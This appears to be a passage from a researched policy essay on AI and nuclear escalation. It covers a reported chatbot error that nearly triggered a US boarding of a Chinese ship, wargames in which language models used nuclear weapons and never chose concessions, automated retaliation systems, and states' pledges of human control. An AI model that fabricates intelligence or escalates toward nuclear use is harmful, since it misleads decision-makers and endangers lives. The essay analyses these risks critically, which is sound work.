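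The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. American forces began preparing to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board it and military aircraft already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's error and called the operation off. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

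The account comes from four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. One source said the report "almost started a war". That may be too strong, since a boarding would not necessarily have led to a fight, and a fight would still have been several steps away from nuclear use. But a boarding would have been a confrontation between two nuclear-armed states over a false claim, and an escalatory pathway could begin that way.

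*CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), an article on the case in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, notes that many social media users accused the US military of blaming AI for its own weaknesses. It also cites two grave errors from before such tools existed: the false intelligence about weapons of mass destruction that preceded the invasion of Iraq, and the mistaken bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan.

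This objection is fair and suggests that AI mostly worsens an old risk. But a convincing false report now seems to take much less work to produce. One analyst with a chatbot produced both the conclusion and a document in the familiar format, which apparently made the report look like ordinary intelligence. Writing it by hand would have forced someone to spend more time with the evidence, and might have exposed the mistake.

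The case also complicates one of Chernavskikh and Palayer's remedies, requiring several layers of human authorization before any nuclear use. People were involved throughout the preparations for the boarding, but nobody caught the error until some of them checked the original intelligence. Additional approvals help only if at least one person does that check. Schuler adds that, according to CNN, the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

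### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. They had models control eight fictional nations in three scenarios, running each scenario ten times per model. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

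*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

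At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into full-scale war. The models never chose any of the eight available kinds of concession, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time in response to nuclear threats and strikes.

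Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The sample is small, since 17% appears to mean one case in six. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

Leo Keay reports less extreme results in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. He thinks abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. His own simulations include a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a conflict between the United States, China and Russia in 2035. He gave an unnamed language model material on doctrine, past cases and wargames, told it to weigh escalation against restraint, and repeated the process hundreds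 of times.

In Keay's simulations, the side that used nuclear weapons first tended to do so when it was about to lose the conventional war in the region, before its survival as a state was in danger. The strikes were usually limited and aimed at military operations. Most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining amid severe damage, and decisive victories were rare.

### What the simulations can show

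These results don't show that a real AI adviser would recommend nuclear strikes 95% of the time. Payne's models had to play leaders and try to win, and their briefings encouraged boldness. One leader was supposed to be unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated may just have been following these instructions. An official would more often ask a real adviser a narrower question, such as what a troop movement means, and could reject the answer.

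The results also depend on details that should not matter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. It also cites Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

Keay's hundreds of repetitions give a better estimate of what his model does, but they don't show whether presidents would do the same. He reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players and from political-military analysis, which is better evidence. However, he also fed insights from wargames into the model, so its agreement with the human players is weaker evidence than it seems.

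The simulations are more useful as a warning about testing. If a model can be restrained in an open-ended game and use nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, a government can't assume that an AI adviser that behaved well in a calm test will do so in a crisis. Even if the games are unrealistic, a few examples are enough to show that good behaviour in one setting does not guarantee it in another.

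### How AI could make escalation less likely

Keay thinks refusing to use AI for analysis would also be a risk. AI could explore far more scenarios than past crises and wargames provide, and show leaders where escalation tends to get out of control and where they could still contain it. He sees its value in mapping the paths a war could take, and thinks it shouldn't be judged on whether it can predict which one the war will take.

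Rehearsal of this kind is also safer than advice in the middle of a crisis, because officials have months to question the results and a mistake does not immediately affect any forces. The danger is that they come to trust the simulations too much. If leaders believed, because of simulations, that a limited nuclear war would stay limited, they might be more willing to start one.

Better information could help during the crisis itself. The same kind of tool that misidentified the Chinese cargo could check a report against its sources and flag every unsupported claim. It would have to work separately from the system that wrote the report, and a person would still have to read the sources before anyone acted. But this would take minutes, and there seems to have been time in the case of the Chinese ship.

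Surveillance can also calm a crisis. A state that fears an attack could use AI to confirm that its rival's launchers are still in their garrisons and its bombers are not loading weapons. Updates once or twice a day might be enough for this, whereas an attacker needs to know where each launcher is at the moment of the strike. Some level of surveillance can therefore reassure one side without exposing the other's missiles, although better AI will make it harder to stop at that level. When launchers do leave their garrisons, images alone can't show whether the rival is hiding them or preparing to fire. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest that military hotlines and notification arrangements could help with the risks from military AI, and either would let the rival explain the movement before the other side acts on it.

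## How does AI change declared nuclear policy, and what have states promised about human control?

AI could lead states to plan for nuclear use in more situations and with less time to think, even if people still make every decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control over nuclear weapons. But these promises are mostly about who decides and hardly limit the circumstances in which a leader might order a launch.

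*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes how fear of a rival's AI could change a state's nuclear posture and doctrine. The paper doesn't use Wan's four pathways, but the changes it describes fit the doctrinal pathway best, because they make more kinds of nuclear launch part of a state's policy.

### Launch on warning

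A state that fears AI will expose its missiles can build more silos, put missiles on mobile launchers, or plan to launch on warning. Silos and launchers take years to build, but a state with good sensors can change its launch plans quickly. The same fear can still lead to safer choices, because a president has less reason to fire missiles early if they can survive an attack. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for example, argued for American road-mobile missiles in case AI and better sensors make submarines easier to find.

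The United States has the option to launch on warning, though its officials tend to call it "launch under attack". Su and colleagues find that term misleading, since American missiles would leave before any enemy warhead exploded. The US government thinks China may be moving toward launch on warning too, citing China's new silos as evidence. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, said in 2020 that China could retaliate before enemy weapons landed. Some analysts see similar signs in India, which is putting its Agni missiles in canisters that allow crews to fit the warheads in advance.

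China and India could both do this without changing the wording of their promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but those promises would not prevent a launch after a false alarm.

So far, nobody has directly linked AI to these Chinese and Indian efforts. AI could matter more if it makes warning systems look dependable, because a government will launch on a warning only if it trusts its sensors. Cutting false alarms by 90% would not make the system any safer if the government also stopped waiting for an impact before launching.

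### More grounds for a nuclear reply

Several states have also extended the list of attacks that might bring a nuclear response. France acknowledged in 2017 that cyber and space incidents could cross the nuclear threshold, and in 2018 the United States added the undefined category of "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". North Korea's 2022 law allows pre-emptive nuclear use in the event of an attack, even by a state without nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Russia revised its doctrine on using nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear state that attacks it with a nuclear power's support.

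AI probably explains little of this. The French and American texts predate today's AI systems, and Russia revised its doctrine during its war in Ukraine. But AI may give governments another reason to widen their doctrines, because it makes it cheaper for weaker states to threaten NC3. Su and colleagues suggest that Japan, for example, may seek cyber and electronic weapons that could disrupt an adversary's radars and communications. A nuclear-armed state with many such neighbours might threaten nuclear retaliation to deter them from attacking its NC3.

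The threat might work, but it would also tie nuclear use to events that are hard to interpret, because a state can detect an intrusion without knowing its purpose. In a dialogue, Chinese and American experts identified the risks of spies entering NC3 networks only to gather intelligence and of a third party attacking those networks to provoke a war.

### Automated retaliation

The Soviet Union went further and automated part of its retaliation with a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how the system worked once someone had switched it on. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. If the link was down, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

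A serious argument for such a system is that leaders who know retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an AI-based version, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time to respond.

Schwartz and Horowitz studied a more aggressive use of automation, in which a state threatens to let a computer strike first. Their argument builds on Thomas Schelling's work. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably bring retaliation. Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver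 has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, because the computer will carry out the threat even if the consequences are ruinous, unless someone has programmed it not to.

They tested this on British respondents with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Everyone first read that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO does so. Some respondents were told that Putin would make the final decision, and others that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Members of Parliament (MPs) read both the Putin and the AI versions of the threat,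 in random order.

In the 2023 survey of the public, making the threat explicit rather than vague raised the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon from 35% to 56%. It lowered support for using missiles and aircraft anyway from 54% to 45%. The table shows the effect of adding automation to an explicit threat.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
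|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry it out | Up 12 points | Up | No clear change |
| Willingness to defy it | Down | No clear change | Down 9 points |
| Belief that Russia might launch by accident | Up 13 points | Up | No clear change |

The 2024 survey of the public was a harder test because Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision.

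The MPs' answers don't fit the theory well. They thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out either threat, at just under 40%, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters. The second explanation would mean that automation mattered more as an excuse than as a source of fear.

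The scenario also showed automation at its most convincing, because respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, a government could announce an automatic system but secretly keep a way to stop it, and its adversary would know this was possible. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubts could weaken the threat.

A leader who couldn't stop the system would also be unable to stop it after a false alarm. In the earlier example of an AI that invents threat data, the illustrative risk of a mistaken launch was 1 in 10 million per year. If operators and the leader could no longer intervene, leaving only the redundant systems, that risk would rise to 1 in 1,000. An override would restore the protection, but it would also let the leader back out of the threat. Perimeter was less exposed to this problem because it required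 an actual nuclear explosion and left the launch to a person. Schwartz and Horowitz say their results are no reason to build automated launch systems, but they worry that some governments will be tempted.

### What states have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the commitments nuclear-armed states have made on human control. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made theirs in a joint working paper in August 2022. The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which Pakistan also endorsed, uses the same wording. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

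In October 2025, Su and colleagues still found no clear official position from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea, which left five of the nine nuclear-armed states with a commitment to human control. Russia and India have since made statements. The wording varies a good deal.

| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2022; REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, where they are critical |
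| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions | No |
| India, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Not explicitly |
| Russia's report to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

Without the word "informing", a state could let software detect an attack, assess it and recommend a reply, and still keep its promise as long as the president gave the order. China has accepted only the narrower wording in the nuclear context. In a November 2025 white paper, it also called for human control over all relevant weapons systems.

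### American law and policy

The defence act makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This policy is weaker than a bill introduced in Congress in 2023, which would have barred federal spending on a nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon.

In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions. The Arms Control Association treats this as reaffirming the 2022 policy, but the new wording no longer refers to "all actions critical to" informing the president, so it may be easier to satisfy.

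A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 also ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while keeping its systems controllable and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). The Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. In March, the commander of US nuclear forces had told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission.

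### The United Nations vote and the 2026 treaty conference

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In it, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

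None of the nuclear weapon states voted for the Assembly's resolution, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies. They included governments that had already made much the same promise the resolution demanded. They may have disliked its opening, which describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use.

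The United States voted against the resolution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's objection to a different resolution, on military AI in general. The delegation feared that this second resolution would lead to centralized global control of the technology. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, Israel and North Korea also opposed.

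The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty produced no joint commitment on AI either, because it ended without an agreed outcome document. Kimball (2026) notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that this was the third failure in a row. The United States and Russia made their 2026 promises in national reports to the conference, so each government can change its position without consulting anyone.

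### What counts as human control?

Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is "in the loop" if an operator must select and authorize specific targets. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action but doesn't need to approve it. In a nuclear launch, a human on the loop could have a few minutes to notice an error and cancel an order.

States have argued about such terms for years in talks on autonomous conventional weapons. Britain says the right kind of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation. The United States prefers the term "human judgment", and Russia rejects the concept of "meaningful" control. Governments also disagree about what people would be controlling. Su and colleagues report that in China NC3 refers mainly to software, while in the United States it also covers the infrastructure for planning and decision-making.

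The vague wording could allow even a system like Perimeter. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, machines determined that an attack had taken place and that the leadership was probably dead, after which a person in a bunker could launch. A government could plausibly call this human control because a person made the final decision. A promise that covers "informing" the decision might rule Perimeter out, but only if someone established which of the machines' steps were critical.

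It is also unclear how permanent the promises are. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces called it "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision, because his forces had not yet fully studied the technology. This objection could disappear as AI improves. Russia's 2026 report was firmer, describing human involvement as an "immutable constant".

### Do the promises change doctrine?

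Wan proposed reducing the risk of doctrinal use, meaning nuclear use under a state's declared policy, by stigmatizing it, narrowing the conditions for it and clarifying the policy. States' promises to keep humans in control do almost nothing to narrow the conditions, because a president with full control can still launch on warning or answer a cyberattack with a nuclear weapon.

Promises of human control clarify doctrine a little by ruling out a machine that launches without a person. If rivals believe them, an automated threat like the one in the British surveys becomes harder to make. But outsiders can't easily check, because a government could change the software without visibly changing its missiles. Clearer doctrine may also leave leaders less room to hold back if it spells out which attacks would bring a nuclear reply. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found in a 2023 study that the American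 public punishes leaders for abandoning explicit nuclear threats, but not vague ones.

Promising human control could even weaken the stigma against nuclear use. Officials from some non-nuclear states have worried in private meetings that such a promise makes nuclear use by humans look legitimate. Partly for this reason, the United States dropped the promise from its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support. The concern has some merit, but a government can support the promise and still condemn nuclear use by anyone.

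A bigger weakness of promising human control is that leaders may freely make decisions based on bad advice. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their suspicions. Schwartz and Horowitz say its bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. A promise to keep the final decision in human hands would have made no difference, because people already made all the decisions.

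### Turning the principle into rules

Su and colleagues want nuclear-armed states to discuss, function by function, which features of AI they find destabilizing, which states could do without first agreeing on what human control means. They also propose that India and Pakistan, among others, consider hotlines for incidents involving AI, and that states agree on rules of conduct for risky encounters. Those rules would follow the model of a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for their navies at sea.

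Their most concrete proposal is a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. Experts believe that none is in operation yet, so no state would have to give one up. However, Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The ban might have to cover every drone that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional weapon, since a government could otherwise claim that its system was conventional. States would find this broader ban much harder to agree on, because their armed forces want such drones for conventional wars.

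The Arms Control Association has taken up the same problem. A feature in its magazine, *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Kimball, the association's director, set out what such safeguards could be in a speech in July 2026:

- Command systems would contain barriers that block any step towards nuclear use without human approval.
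- AI used for early warning would have no physical connection to launch systems.
- Planners would not use AI to choose nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war.
- Nuclear-armed states would move away from plans for prompt retaliation and declare that their weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack.
- They would report regularly to a standing international group of experts on their use of AI in command systems.

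The physical separation is the easiest of these to define, and engineers could inspect it, but it would not stop a leader from acting on a false warning. The limit on targeting goes further because it covers part of the advice leaders receive. It would be hard to verify, since a target list looks the same whether a person or a program drew it up.

Of Kimball's proposals, ending prompt retaliation would probably do the most good. It would give leaders time to question a warning, and it is the only one that narrows doctrine as Wan recommended. A government that doubts its second-strike capability may accept only the other safeguards, but it would then still have only minutes to exercise human control.

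New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons than about a return to the old treaties. It thinks cooperation may have more potential where the two fields meet than elsewhere in either. The centre has started a project to find measures that Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept.
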